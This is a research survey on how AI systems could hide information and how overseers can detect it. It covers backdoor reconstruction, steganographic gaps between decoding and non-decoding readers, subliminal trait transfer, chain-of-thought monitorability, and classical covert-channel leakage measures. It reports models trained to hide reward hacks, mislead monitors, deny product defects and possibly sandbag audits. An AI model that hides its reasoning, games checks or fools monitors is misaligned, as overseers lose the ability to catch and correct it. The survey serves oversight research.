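Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of the training examples, any training procedure that installs the rule is also an algorithm for learning it from labelled examples. An auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises triggers equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install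 it this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the auditor's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. A key can therefore stay hidden in the weights only if it gets there in some way other than training, for example if someone writes the weights directly.

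The auditor needs labelled examples of triggers, which may be difficult to obtain, and the theorem is about reconstructing a known backdoor, not detecting one. It is still mildly reassuring about codes that might arise in ordinary training, since the later layers would have to learn from data how to read them. But the theorem doesn't directly cover such codes, because their rule isn't fixed in advance and the two halves of the network develop it together.

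### Comparing readers who can and cannot decode

An overseer who has no sample of innocent signals and can't find a key can still study how a signal affects its readers' decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people and models hide messages to achieve something, so a hidden message should improve the decisions of a reader who can decode it. The paper compares a Receiver, which may know the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't.

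Both readers attempt the same task with and without the signal. For each reader, the usable information is

I = (best expected score with the signal) − (best expected score without it)

This extends Xu and colleagues' usable information, which used log loss, to any score, such as accuracy. The steganographic gap is the Receiver's I minus the Sentinel's I. Dividing the gap by the Receiver's I gives the normalised gap, 1 − I(Sentinel) / I(Receiver), which is the share of the signal's usefulness that the Sentinel can't obtain.

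In the masked-bit example, the Receiver's accuracy in guessing S rises from 50 to 100 percent with the key. The Sentinel's accuracy stays at 50 percent, so the normalised gap is 1, and the auditor detects a leak that HSIC and probes would miss. The auditor needs access to a reader that has the key, but not the key itself or a sample of innocent signals.

When a model writes a chain of thought and then uses it, that reader is the model itself. The hidden content is then in K, the channel that the overseer reads. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a task in which a model has to keep track of a coin through a series of flips. They trained one version of a model to reason in plain language, one to use a small private vocabulary, and one to use a larger private vocabulary. The results for the version with the larger vocabulary as Receiver were:

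| Sentinel | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Sentinel's gain in accuracy | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language version | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Version with the smaller vocabulary | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| The Receiver itself | 0.52 | about 0.52 | about 0 |

A gap of zero means that the Sentinel gains as much from the signal as the Receiver, which can happen when the signal leaks a lot. In another experiment, a model learned to encode a loan decision in the tone of its summary of the application, a code that any capable reader can pick up. With the summary, both readers predicted the decision with 88 percent accuracy, and the gap was not positive.

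The gap also depends on the task the auditor chooses. When the researchers put the words of a mathematical argument into cipher but left the digits alone, the gap was close to zero for predicting the answer but large for detecting remarks about being tested, which they had inserted into some of the texts. An auditor who tried only the first task would have missed what the cipher concealed.

The definition uses the best score that each type of reader could achieve, but the auditor has only the scors that its prompts elicit. The auditor raises a false alarm if the Sentinel could have done better, and may miss a hidden message if the Receiver could have. A Receiver that recognises the audit could also underperform on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than in an ordinary test, because ignoring the signal would be conspicuous, so the Receiver has to match the Sentinel's score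 without knowing what it is. The auditor must also be able to replay the signal to both readers in a controlled setting, and the hidden content has to affect the task at hand, because a message that matters only weeks later would leave no gap between their scores.

Even a perfectly measured gap applies only to the chosen Receiver. If the intended reader is a person or another model with a key the auditor lacks, the auditor has no Receiver to test.

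*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an auditor could underestimate a reader's ability to decode hidden messages. Three small commercial models were asked to hide short messages in ordinary answers and then recover them. Given the same 158 texts, one model recovered 157 of the messages, another 19 and the third one. On a separate set of 72 texts, explaining how to extract the hidden symbols raised the weakest model's score from 5 to 57. Across all 7,200 texts, a simple program could reconstruct the message in 168 cases where the model had failed. A failed attempt to decode a text is therefore weak evidence that it contains no message.

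The researchers told the models in these experiments to hide messages, so the results measure ability and don't show how often models do this unprompted. The strongest models in late 2026 are considerably more capable than the ones tested and may be better at hiding and recovering messages.

### Hidden signals that nobody intended

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a trait to another through data that appear unrelated to that trait. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then trained a copy of the teacher's original model, the student, on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher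 to student in this way.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the student starts with the original weights, and the teacher has those weights plus a small change, Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student is trained to imitate the teacher with a squared-error loss, one small gradient step changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student's weights therefore don't move away from the teacher's, and they usually move closer, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a single small step.

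The shared starting point acts like a key, although nobody chose it for that purpose. When the teacher and student came from different original models, the preference generally didn't transfer. Unlike the masked bit, the numbers have no cryptographic protection. The student could learn the preference only if the distribution of the numbers depended on it, so an independence test with enough labelled sequences might detect that dependence.

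The choice of Sentinel matters for the same reason. In an experiment with enciphered reasoning, Anwar and colleagues found smaller gaps when the Sentinel was based on the same model as the Receiver than when it was based on a newer one. They suggest that related models may partly share the ability to decode such text, although stricter safeguards in the newer model could also explain the difference. An overseer using a trusted model from another family to look for the owl preference would probably have found nothing in the numbers.

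## Can information theory show that a written chain of thought carries the reasoning?

When a model reasons in writing, the text is the monitored channel, K, and any computation that bypasses it is the unmonitored channel, U. Because U is hard to test, some researchers instead measure how much information K contains about what the model does next.

### A necessary condition for monitoring

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) describe a process in which the prompt, X, influences the chain of thought, and the two together influence the output, O. The safety-relevant variable, S, is a property of the output, such as whether a program passes its tests by cheating, so it depends only on X and O.

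They compare two ideal monitors that know exactly how the model behaves. One sees only the prompt, and the other also sees the text. The uplift, δ, is the accuracy gained by adding the text:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(S;K | X))

If the text provides 0.02 nats of information about S, reading it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. A slightly more careful proof halves this limit to 10 points. That is about the most 0.02 nats can achieve, since text that raises accuracy from 50 to 60 percent provides about that much information. Reliable monitoring needs far more information. For a yes-or-no S that the prompt leaves evenly balanced, Anwar and colleagues calculate a minimum of 0.53 bits for 90 percent accuracy and 0.92 bits for 99 percent.

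An overseer may not know in advance which property of the output will matter. The framework therefore also considers what the text reveals about the whole output:

I(O;K | X) = I(S;K | X) + I(O;K | S, X)

The equation holds because the text adds no information about S once X and O are known. Neither term on the right can be negative, so if I(O;K | X) is zero, the text adds no information about any property of the output once X is known, and the uplift is zero for every S.

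A positive value is necessary for uplift but not sufficient, because all the information could be in the last term. Suppose a model writes a sorting program using one of two algorithms, and cheats in half of its runs with each. A text that only names the algorithm gives one bit of information about the output and none about whether the model cheated.

### Ideal monitors and real ones

The condition that I(O;K | X) be positive is necessary only for ideal monitors. If a model always chooses its most likely next token, the prompt determines both the text and the output, so I(O;K | X) is zero even if the model writes out a plan to cheat and follows it. An ideal monitor can predict what the model will do from the prompt alone, so it doesn't need the text, but a real overseer would learn a great deal from reading it.

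The same problem affects U. A language model's activations are a function of the tokens it has processed, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the text can recompute them. U therefore contributes no mutual information beyond X and K, no matter how much of the reasoning happens outside the text. A high I(O;K | X) doesn't show that the text guided the answer either. Anwar and colleagues note that a text can also satisfy the condition by explaining the output after the fact or by containing part of it.

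Real monitors have to estimate how the model behaves. The framework limits the accuracy they lose, compared with the ideal monitor, to √(2ε), where ε is at most the sum of two errors:

- The information gap is the difference between the outputs that the monitor expects after reading the prompt and the text, and the outputs that the model tends to produce.
- The elicitation error is the difference between the monitor's judgement of an output and the correct judgement.

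A monitor that can't interpret a model's private shorthand has a large information gap. If it interprets the shorthand and correctly predicts the program the model will write, but doesn't identify that program as cheating, it has an elicitation error. A copy of the model has no information gap, so it is useful for reading hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to matter more in current models because they think these models are poor at hiding their reasoning.

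Since S depends on the output, an ideal monitor that reads the output is always at least as accurate as one that reads the text. Reading the text can still help in practice, because a stated plan to cheat may be much easier to recognise than the cheating code. The text can therefore contain more usable information than the output, in the sense used earlier for probes.

### Revelation, replacement and misleading text

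In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use a two-by-two model to explain what can increase the conditional mutual information I(O;K | X). A language model's code is either honest or a hack, meaning that it passes the visible tests without solving the task. Its text either describes a hack or looks like ordinary problem-solving. If the language model usually conceals its hacks at first, I(O;K | X) can rise either because it keeps hacking but describes what it is doing (revelation) or because it solves the task honestly instead (replacement).

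The table gives invented counts for 1,000 runs on one prompt and adds a fourth case, in which the text is misleading. The reader accepts every text as accurate.

| | Ordinary text, honest code | Ordinary text, hack | Hack described, hack | Hack described, honest code | Information (bits) | Reader's accuracy | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 800 | 100 | 0 | 0.02 | 20% | 11% |
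| Revelation | 100 | 200 | 700 | 0 | 0.19 | 80% | 78% |
| Replacement | 700 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0.19 | 80% | 33% |
| Misleading text | 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 | 0.53 | 10% | 10% |

Revelation and replacement produce the same information and the same accuracy, but very different models. After revelation, 900 of the 1,000 programs are still hacks, and the reader catches most of them. Replacement leaves only 300 hacks, but the reader misses two thirds of them.

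The misleading text provides the most information, but a reader who takes it at face value is right only 10 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A reader who knew to take each text as meaning the opposite would be right 90 percent of the time. Swapping the meanings of the two kinds of text is a reversible relabelling, so it doesn't change the mutual information. If the reversal is perfect, a case that Anwar and colleagues also mention, the text provides one full bit of information and a reader who takes it at face value is always wrong.

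A text can also mislead without reversing its meaning. Suppose every text looks like ordinary problem-solving, but 90 percent of texts without a worked example precede hacks, compared with 10 percent of texts with one. If the two kinds are equally common, the texts again carry 0.53 bits of information about hacking, but a reader who takes them at face value catches no hacks.

In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to solve simple equations while making a monitor believe that its reasoning would lead to the wrong answer. Without a reward for information, the model left steps out of its text and still solved almost 60 percent of the equations, while the monitor rejected nearly every text. They then trained the model five times with the reward. One version stopped misleading the monitor and solved almost every equation. Three others still misled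 it part of the time, for example by writing errors that they ignored in their answers. The last wrote text that the monitor couldn't follow and had by far the highest information estimate, although it solved far fewer equations. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so it fully counts information written in a code that only the model can read.

### Rewarding information during training

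To calculate the reward, Anwar and colleagues sample 16 responses to each prompt. For each response, they take the log probability of the output given its own text, subtract the log of the output's average probability across all 16 texts, and divide the difference by the length of the output. The reward is high when a text predicts its own output much better than the other texts do.

They tested this in three environments where a model can fool an automatic check:

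- In MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the model sees two tests and can write code that passes only those. A third, hidden test exposes this.
- In BigMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, the check accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In Lean4, the model translates mathematical statements into the Lean language. The check only requires the result to compile, so a trivial statement passes.

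The models and the monitor each had 7 billion parameters. The experiments compared three setups: a reward for passing the check, that reward plus another when the monitor detected no hack, and both of these plus the information reward. For reference, an oracle reward used the true labels to favour texts that led the monitor to the right verdict. The table gives the monitor's accuracy at the end of training. The figure in brackets is the share of outputs that were not hacks, which is also the accuracy of a monitor that always answers "no hack".

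| Reward | BigMath | MBPP | Lean4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 32% (1%) | 92% (4%) | 16% (15%) |
| Task and monitor | 6% (3%) | 28% (28%) | 1% (2%) |
| Task, monitor and information | 94% (99%) | 89% (88%) | 51% (74%) |
| Task, monitor and oracle | 94% (99%) | 94% (95%) | 81% (94%) |

The information reward greatly reduced hacking, and on BigMath and MBPP it brought the monitor's accuracy close to the oracle result without using any labels. But the accuracy figures are poor evidence that the chains of thought became more revealing, because after this training a monitor that always answered "no hack" would have done about as well on MBPP and better in the other two environments. The drop in hacking alone could explain most of the improvement in accuracy.

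The information estimate is also a poor guide to the monitor's accuracy. It was close to zero on MBPP with only the task reward, while the monitor was right 92 percent of the time, because 96 percent of the outputs were hacks. On BigMath, the estimate was negative in every setting except the one that included it in the reward. True mutual information is never negative, so the estimate is not a reliable measurement, though it can still work as a training signal.

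Other evidence suggests that the texts did improve. Another language model graded each text from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contains. Training with the information reward gave coverage of 2.5 on Lean4 and 2.6 on MBPP, compared with 1.0 and 1.7 for training on the task and monitor rewards. Legibility was close to 4 in every setting, including those where the monitor missed almost every hack. On BigMath and Lean4, models trained only on the task also wrote genuine-looking reasoning and then submitted a hack, although their training did not reward fooling a monitor.

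### Repairing a model that hides its hacks

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues use the information reward after other training has made a model's reasoning less revealing. They concentrate the reward on the least informative texts and penalise changes in the outputs that follow a given text, which discourages the model from giving old words new meanings.

For one test, they trained a model on MBPP to hide its hacks from a monitor, then applied the new training without any reward for correct code or for the monitor's verdicts:

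| | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86% | 11% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the penalty | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% |
| After, with the penalty | 27% | 49% | 37% | 3.9% |

Without the penalty, most of the programs were neither hacks nor correct. With the penalty, the monitor's accuracy was about 80 percent, compared with 73 percent for always answering "no hack", so the text did help here. The monitor caught 9 hacks in 768 programs before training and an average of 74 afterwards, so training must have produced hacks that were easier to detect. Training could also have raised the share of hacks caught by eliminating the best-hidden ones, but that would not explain the increase in the number caught.

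The same calculation gives a different result for a customer-support model. Fine-tuning on invented documents about monitoring had led this model to deny product defects and disguise its reasoning. Post-training reduced denials from 56 to 25 percent of responses about defective products, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 40 to 93 percent. The monitor therefore caught about 22 denials per 100 responses before post-training and 23 after. The higher catch rate could have come entirely from removing denials the monitor missed, without making any remaining denial easier to detect.

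Post-training also helped a model whose reasoning had been shortened to save computation. It recovered 56 percent of the loss in a combined score for coverage and legibility on graduate-level science questions, while keeping 80 percent of the savings. On three safety benchmarks, it helped two text monitors and a probe on the model's activations predict unsafe responses. On HarmBench, one of the three, one text monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 64 to 75 percent, and the probe's rose from 71 to 80 percent. Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, so a monitor can't raise it by always giving the more common answer.

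### Does the answer depend on the text?

Swapping texts between models provides more direct evidence that the text affects the answer. Anwar and colleagues gave the MBPP model that hid its hacks the reasoning written by the repaired models, and had it write the code:

| Model that wrote the text | Model that wrote the code | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 12% |
| Original | Repaired | 11% |
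| Repaired | Original | 48% |
| Repaired | Repaired | 48% |

The success rate depended almost entirely on which model wrote the text. In this case, the text influenced the code, and the repair worked mainly by changing what the model wrote before coding.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) compares the effect of intervening on a model's internal states at the written reasoning tokens with the effect at control tokens elsewhere. The mediation index is the difference between the two effects divided by their sum, and the "Bypass" score is one minus this index. For example, effects of 0.6 at the reasoning tokens and 0.2 at the control tokens would give a Bypass score of 0.5. When both effects are very small, the method sets the index to zero and Bypass to its maximum, so a high score can mean that the intervention was too weak rather than that the model ignored its written reasoning.

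Other work suggests that readers cannot easily see which parts of the reasoning matter. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) alters one written step, deletes everything after it and makes the model continue. It finds that even when the answer can be predicted from the text, editing the text does not reliably control the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the wording identifies influential steps reasonably well in incorrect responses but hardly at all in correct ones.

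Anwar and colleagues also looked for passages that change the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On the science questions, 42 percent of the original model's texts contained at least one such passage, and post-training raised the share only slightly, to between 43 and 46 percent. The other texts may still influence the answer through many small steps, whose combined effect this test does not measure.

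The written chain of thought may also be only one of several ways the model can reach the same answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds that a set of internal features has similar effects whether a model reasons in writing or answers directly.

Monitoring can improve without the model relying more on the text. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Monitors often became better at detecting the influence of hints, especially early in training. The improvement was mainly associated with more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, and often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. I(O;K | X) cannot exceed the entropy of the output given the prompt, so more predictable outputs lower its maximum possible value. A monitor's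 accuracy can therefore rise while this mutual information falls.

### Written and unwritten reasoning

If readable text were essential for monitoring, models that reason without it should be much harder to monitor. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* with versions of a one-billion-parameter language model. One version wrote out its reasoning and another answered immediately. Two more, trained with the CODI and SIM-CoT methods, used latent reasoning, in which a short series of internal vectors replaces the written steps. CODI trains these vectors by matching the model's internal state just before the answer to that of a model that reasons in writing. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to reconstruct a written step from each vector.

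The researchers added a hint to each question, a sentence suggesting the correct answer. S is 1 if the model gives that answer with the hint but a different answer without it. The original models used hints at very different rates, and some hardly used them at all, so the researchers fine-tuned all of them to rely on hints.

The text monitors were language models trained to predict S from the question and the model's visible output, including any reasoning. For latent reasoning, another version also received the words that correspond to each vector under the logit lens, a standard tool for translating internal states into tokens. The probes used the activations at the answer. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the ranking score used in the chest X-ray test. Chance is 0.5.

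| Task | Reasoning | Visible text | With logit-lens words | Probe | Probe on a new data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Written | 0.92 | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics | CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics | SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics | None | 0.87 | – | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| General questions | Written | 0.68 | – | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| General questions | CODI | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
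| General questions | SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| General questions | None | 0.71 | – | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In mathematics, the text monitor did better when the model wrote out its reasoning, but the probes did about equally well on every model. On general questions, the text monitor did worst on the model that wrote out its reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is written. Even with access to the model, the probe for SIM-CoT fell almost to chance on a new set of general questions.

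The written mathematics helped the text monitor detect reliance on the hint mainly when it failed to support the answer. Among responses that relied on the hint, 79 percent gave an answer that contradicted the last written calculation, compared with 4 percent of the others. For example, the model might calculate 80 and then give the hinted answer of 60. On general questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for the hinted option, and only 26 percent of the responses that relied on the hint contained a mismatch. Creating artificial mismatches by swapping in reasoning from other questions raised the monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82. The monitor therefore detected reliance on the hint partly from signs that the text had not carried the reasoning.

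The models in this experiment always chose the most likely next token, so the prompt determined everything they wrote and I(O;K | X) was exactly zero. The text monitor still scored 0.92 in mathematics, because the text gave it information about the model's behavior that it could not work out from the prompt.

Because the hint was always correct, a monitor could score well by learning which questions the model would have got wrong without it, rather than by detecting that the model used it. This may explain how a text monitor scored 0.87 on the mathematics model that showed no reasoning. The probes could have used the same shortcut. Larger models that pick up hints without special training may behave differently.

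## How does computer security measure leakage?

Computer security researchers have worked since the 1970s on a problem much like the overseer's. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program should return its results to the customer and transmit nothing to the program's owner. Wrong results are evidence that the program does its job badly, but a data leak usually leaves no sign.

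The program could write to a file that its owner can read, or send its owner a message, but an operating system can block both. It could also encode data in the bill, which the owner has to see, or in how heavily it loads the computer, which other programs can measure. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for paths like the load, which nobody intended for communication. The bill resembles the labelled concept scores of a bottleneck model, because people are supposed to read both and both have room for extra information. For example, a score's second decimal place could identify a breed of cat.

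Lampson points out that a covert channel with any nonzero effect, however small, can carry data reliably. Suppose someone watching the load can guess each transmitted bit correctly 51 percent of the time. By Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, each use then carries up to 0.00029 bits, so a 128-bit key needs about 440,000 uses. A model that answers ten million prompts a day would reach that number in about an hour. This mainly endangers secrets that stay the same from one prompt to the next, such as a password in a chatbot's standing instructions.

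Lampson proposes to block these channels by having the customer decide in advance what the program may put into them. The operating system then enforces the decision, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Enforcement can add substantial overhead. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) cites a method for disguising which websites a person visits that adds about 31 percent to the data sent and 34 percent to the delay. Lampson's alternative, which requires less overhead, is to tolerate some leakage and limit the channel's capacity. Both approaches require finding the channels first, and Lampson doubts that there is any rigorous way to list them all in a moderately complex system.

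### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the absence of leakage an exact definition. One group of users, G, does not interfere with another user, u, if for every possible sequence of commands w,

output to u after w = output to u after w with all of G's commands deleted

For example, suppose a file does not exist at the start, and G can create, change and delete it without interfering with u. Then u will always see that the file doesn't exist, whatever G has done.

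The same idea applies to a model whose prompt consists of a hint, s, and everything else, r. The unmonitored channel U satisfies noninterference if U(r, s) = U(r, s′) for every r, s and s′. This is a claim about an intervention, namely changing the hint while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. It can disagree with the correlation between U and the hint in a sample:

| How the model computes U | Does changing the hint change U? | Do U and the hint depend on each other in the sample? |
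|---|---|---|
| Combines the hint with an unrelated coin flip, as in the one-time pad | Always | No |
| Records the topic, and most hints are in mathematics questions | Never | Yes |
| Copies the hint only after a phrase that is absent from the sample | Only with the phrase | No |

McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* similarly distinguishes information flow, which concerns causes, from information sharing. Goguen and Meseguer's definition of interference excludes anything a user can infer statistically from permitted information, so the topic in the table would not count. An overseer may still care about the topic, because a reader of U could use it to guess whether there is a hint.

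The evidence for noninterference also differs from a statistical test because it is a proof, which covers inputs that nobody has tried. Goguen and Meseguer propose proving that a mathematical model of the system satisfies the policy, and they stress that someone must also verify that the code matches the model.

With a neural network, the overseer can run one prompt with and without the hint and compare the activations. If the computation has no randomness, a single difference disproves noninterference without any statistics. A typical language model shows such a difference immediately, because changing one token alters nearly all the activations at later tokens, if only slightly. Strict noninterference is too demanding for many ordinary programs as well. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* gives the examples of a password checker, which reveals something about the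 password whenever it rejects a wrong guess, and an election, which must publish a total that depends on secret votes. For systems like these, researchers try to measure how much information escapes.

### Smith's example

When Smith wrote in 2009, most researchers in the field were using mutual information as the measure. Smith compared two programs that read a secret of 8k random bits, with every value equally likely. With k = 16, the secret is as long as a common encryption key:

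- The "one-in-eight" program outputs the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, and outputs the number 1 otherwise.
- The "17-bit" program always outputs the last k + 1 bits, which here is 17.

Neither program uses randomness, so the mutual information between secret and output equals the entropy of the output. For the one-in-eight program this is

(7/8) × log₂(8/7) + (1/8) × 8k = k + 0.169

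That is 16.169 bits, compared with 17 for the other program, so the one-in-eight program is slightly safer by this measure. But an attacker who sees its output can guess the entire secret with a probability just above 1/8, compared with 1/2¹¹¹ for the 17-bit program.

The one-in-eight program reveals all 128 bits in one run out of eight. Each of the other runs reveals 0.19 bits, because it shows only that the last three bits are not all zero. No run reveals the average of 16.169 bits. A channel with a small average dependence can therefore still reveal the whole secret on some inputs.

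A more sophisticated use of the average would not help. Fano's inequality is a standard way to turn the remaining uncertainty into an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. For the one-in-eight program, the limit is 13 percent, which is close to the actual chance. For the 17-bit program, it is 14 percent, which is too high by a factor of more than 10³². *Source-level reasoning* (2024) credits Smith's examples with showing that Shannon-style measures could not be used to tell whether a leak was damaging.

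### Measuring the attacker's chance of success

Smith's alternative starts from the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret in one try, which Smith calls its vulnerability:

- Before seeing U: V(S) = max over s of Pr(s)
- After seeing U: V(S | U) = Σ over u of [max over s of Pr(s) Pr(u | s)]

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ [V(S | U) / V(S)]. In the earlier example, where a unit raised the accuracy of guessing a hint from 50 to 82 percent, the leakage is log₂ 1.64, or 0.71 bits, although the mutual information is 0.32 bits. For a program without randomness and a secret with equally likely values, min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the number of possible outputs. The one-in-eight program therefore leaks about 125 bits, and the 17-bit program leaks 17.

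This measure assumes an attacker who gets one guess and wants the whole secret. Smith shows the limits of that assumption with a program that always outputs all but the last three bits of the secret. Like the one-in-eight program, it leaks 125 bits, but an attacker with eight guesses would always find the secret. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, however, the one-in-eight program might be more dangerous, because the attacker can see from its output when a guess is certain to be right.

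Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst specify what the attacker wants. A gain function g(w, s) gives the value, from 0 to 1, of taking action w when the secret is s. The vulnerability becomes the attacker's highest expected gain:

- Before seeing U: V_g(S) = max over w of Σ over s of Pr(s) g(w, s)
- After seeing U: V_g(S | U) = Σ over u of [max over w of Σ over s of Pr(s) Pr(u | s) g(w, s)]

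The g-leakage is again the logarithm of the second divided by the first. A gain function can reward a guess that is close to the secret, or one that gets part of it right. To represent an alarm, it could give 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for not guessing. The table applies this function and two others to a 128-bit secret, with leakage in bits:

| Program | Mutual information | One guess | Eight guesses | Alarm after a wrong guess |
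|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-eight | 16.17 | 125 | 122 | 0.17 |
| 17-bit | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| All but the last three bits | 125 | 125 | 125 | 0 |

With the alarm, only the one-in-eight program helps the attacker, raising their expected gain from 0.5 to 0.5625. The ranking of the three programs depends on the attacker, so an overseer who reports a single number has to say which attacker they assumed.

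Smith also warns that the leakage from one query may not show how quickly leakage accumulates. Suppose one program tells an attacker whether a guess equals a 32-bit secret, and another whether the secret is larger than the guess. With well-chosen guesses, each leaks one bit of min-entropy per query. After 32 queries, an attacker using the equality test has only a 33 in 4.3 billion chance of knowing the secret, while one using the size comparison has found it by binary search. Mutual information distinguishes the two programs, since the equality test's first answer provides less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

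### When the attacker's goal is unknown

An overseer may not know which fact about a prompt a reader of U wants. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a measure for this case. Let X be the whole prompt and let S be anything computed from it, possibly with some randomness. Maximal leakage is the largest factor by which seeing U can multiply the chance of guessing S, over every possible choice of S, expressed as a logarithm. Although the definition involves infinitely many choices, the answer has a short formula when X and U have finitely many values:

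L(X → U) = log₂ Σ over u of [max over x of Pr(u | x)]

If L is at most ℓ bits, the chance of guessing any S from U is at most 2^ℓ times the chance of guessing it without U. Seeing U also raises that chance by at most 1 − 2^(−ℓ), so keeping the rise below one percentage point for every S requires ℓ to be at most 0.0145 bits. Issa and colleagues prove that L is the same if the attacker chooses a target after seeing U, makes several guesses, or tries to maximise some other gain function.

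Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be much larger. For a unit that matches a fair coin flip 51 percent of the time, mutual information is 0.00029 bits and maximal leakage is 0.029 bits, about a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the accuracy approaches 50 percent, so no fixed multiple of mutual information is always an upper bound on maximal leakage.

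The formula includes every possible prompt, however rare. Suppose U has the same value on every prompt except the one in 10,000 that contains a certain phrase, where it takes one of two other values that reveal the hint. Its mutual information with the prompt is 0.0016 bits, but its maximal leakage is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because an attacker might be interested in exactly those prompts. If U instead revealed the hint at random, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on any prompt, its maximal leakage would be only about 0.0001 bits. Issa and colleagues accept this because they assume the designer can tolerate a sufficiently unlikely leak.

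Counting rare prompts in full also protects the overseer if the mix of prompts changes after an audit. But it makes the measure very hard to estimate from data. The required sample grows at least in proportion to 1/θ, where θ is the probability of the rarest possible prompt, so without a lower limit on θ no sample size is enough. Issa and colleagues conclude that designers should make systems easy to analyse.

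All these measures describe a system over many runs, but a monitor may need to decide whether to stop a single run. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, show that comparing uncertainty before and after a single output can mislead. In one example, the secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. When the program reveals that the secret is not 00, the attacker learns the first bit, but the entropy rises from about 0.67 bits to 1, so the apparent leakage is negative. Their solution separates what the attacker believed from what the run has shown to be possible, and judges both the old and new guesses against the latter. The old guess of 00 then has no chance of being right, while the new best guess has a 50 percent chance.

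### A statistical test as a pass mark for hardware

Security laboratories also use statistical tests to decide whether a device leaks too much. A chip that encrypts data draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the numbers it is processing, and attackers can recover secret keys from recordings of its power use. Test Vector Leakage Assessment, or TVLA, looks for this dependence. In its best-known form, it works as follows:

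1. Record the chip's power use many times while it encrypts one fixed input, and many times while it encrypts random inputs, always with the same key.
2. At each moment in the recordings, compare the averages of the two groups with Welch's t-test: t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂), where m, v and n are each group's mean, variance and number of recordings.
3. Flag any moment where t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, which chance alone would produce about once in 100,000 tests.
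4. Repeat the test on separate recordings, and fail the chip if the same moment shows a difference in the same direction.

Because "fixed" or "random" is a yes-or-no label, this comparison of averages is a test of cross-covariance.

The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard, makes TVLA the only required test for one major class of power attacks on symmetric encryption, in which both sides use the same key. It specifies 10,000 recordings for one security level and 100,000 for the next. It also replaces the 4.5 threshold with an ordinary 5 percent significance level. Whitnall and Oswald calculate in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* that, at this level, a chip with no leak would fail more than half the time if each recording had 600 points, even with the repetition. With the 4.5 threshold, false alarms remain very unlikely for recordings with millions of points.

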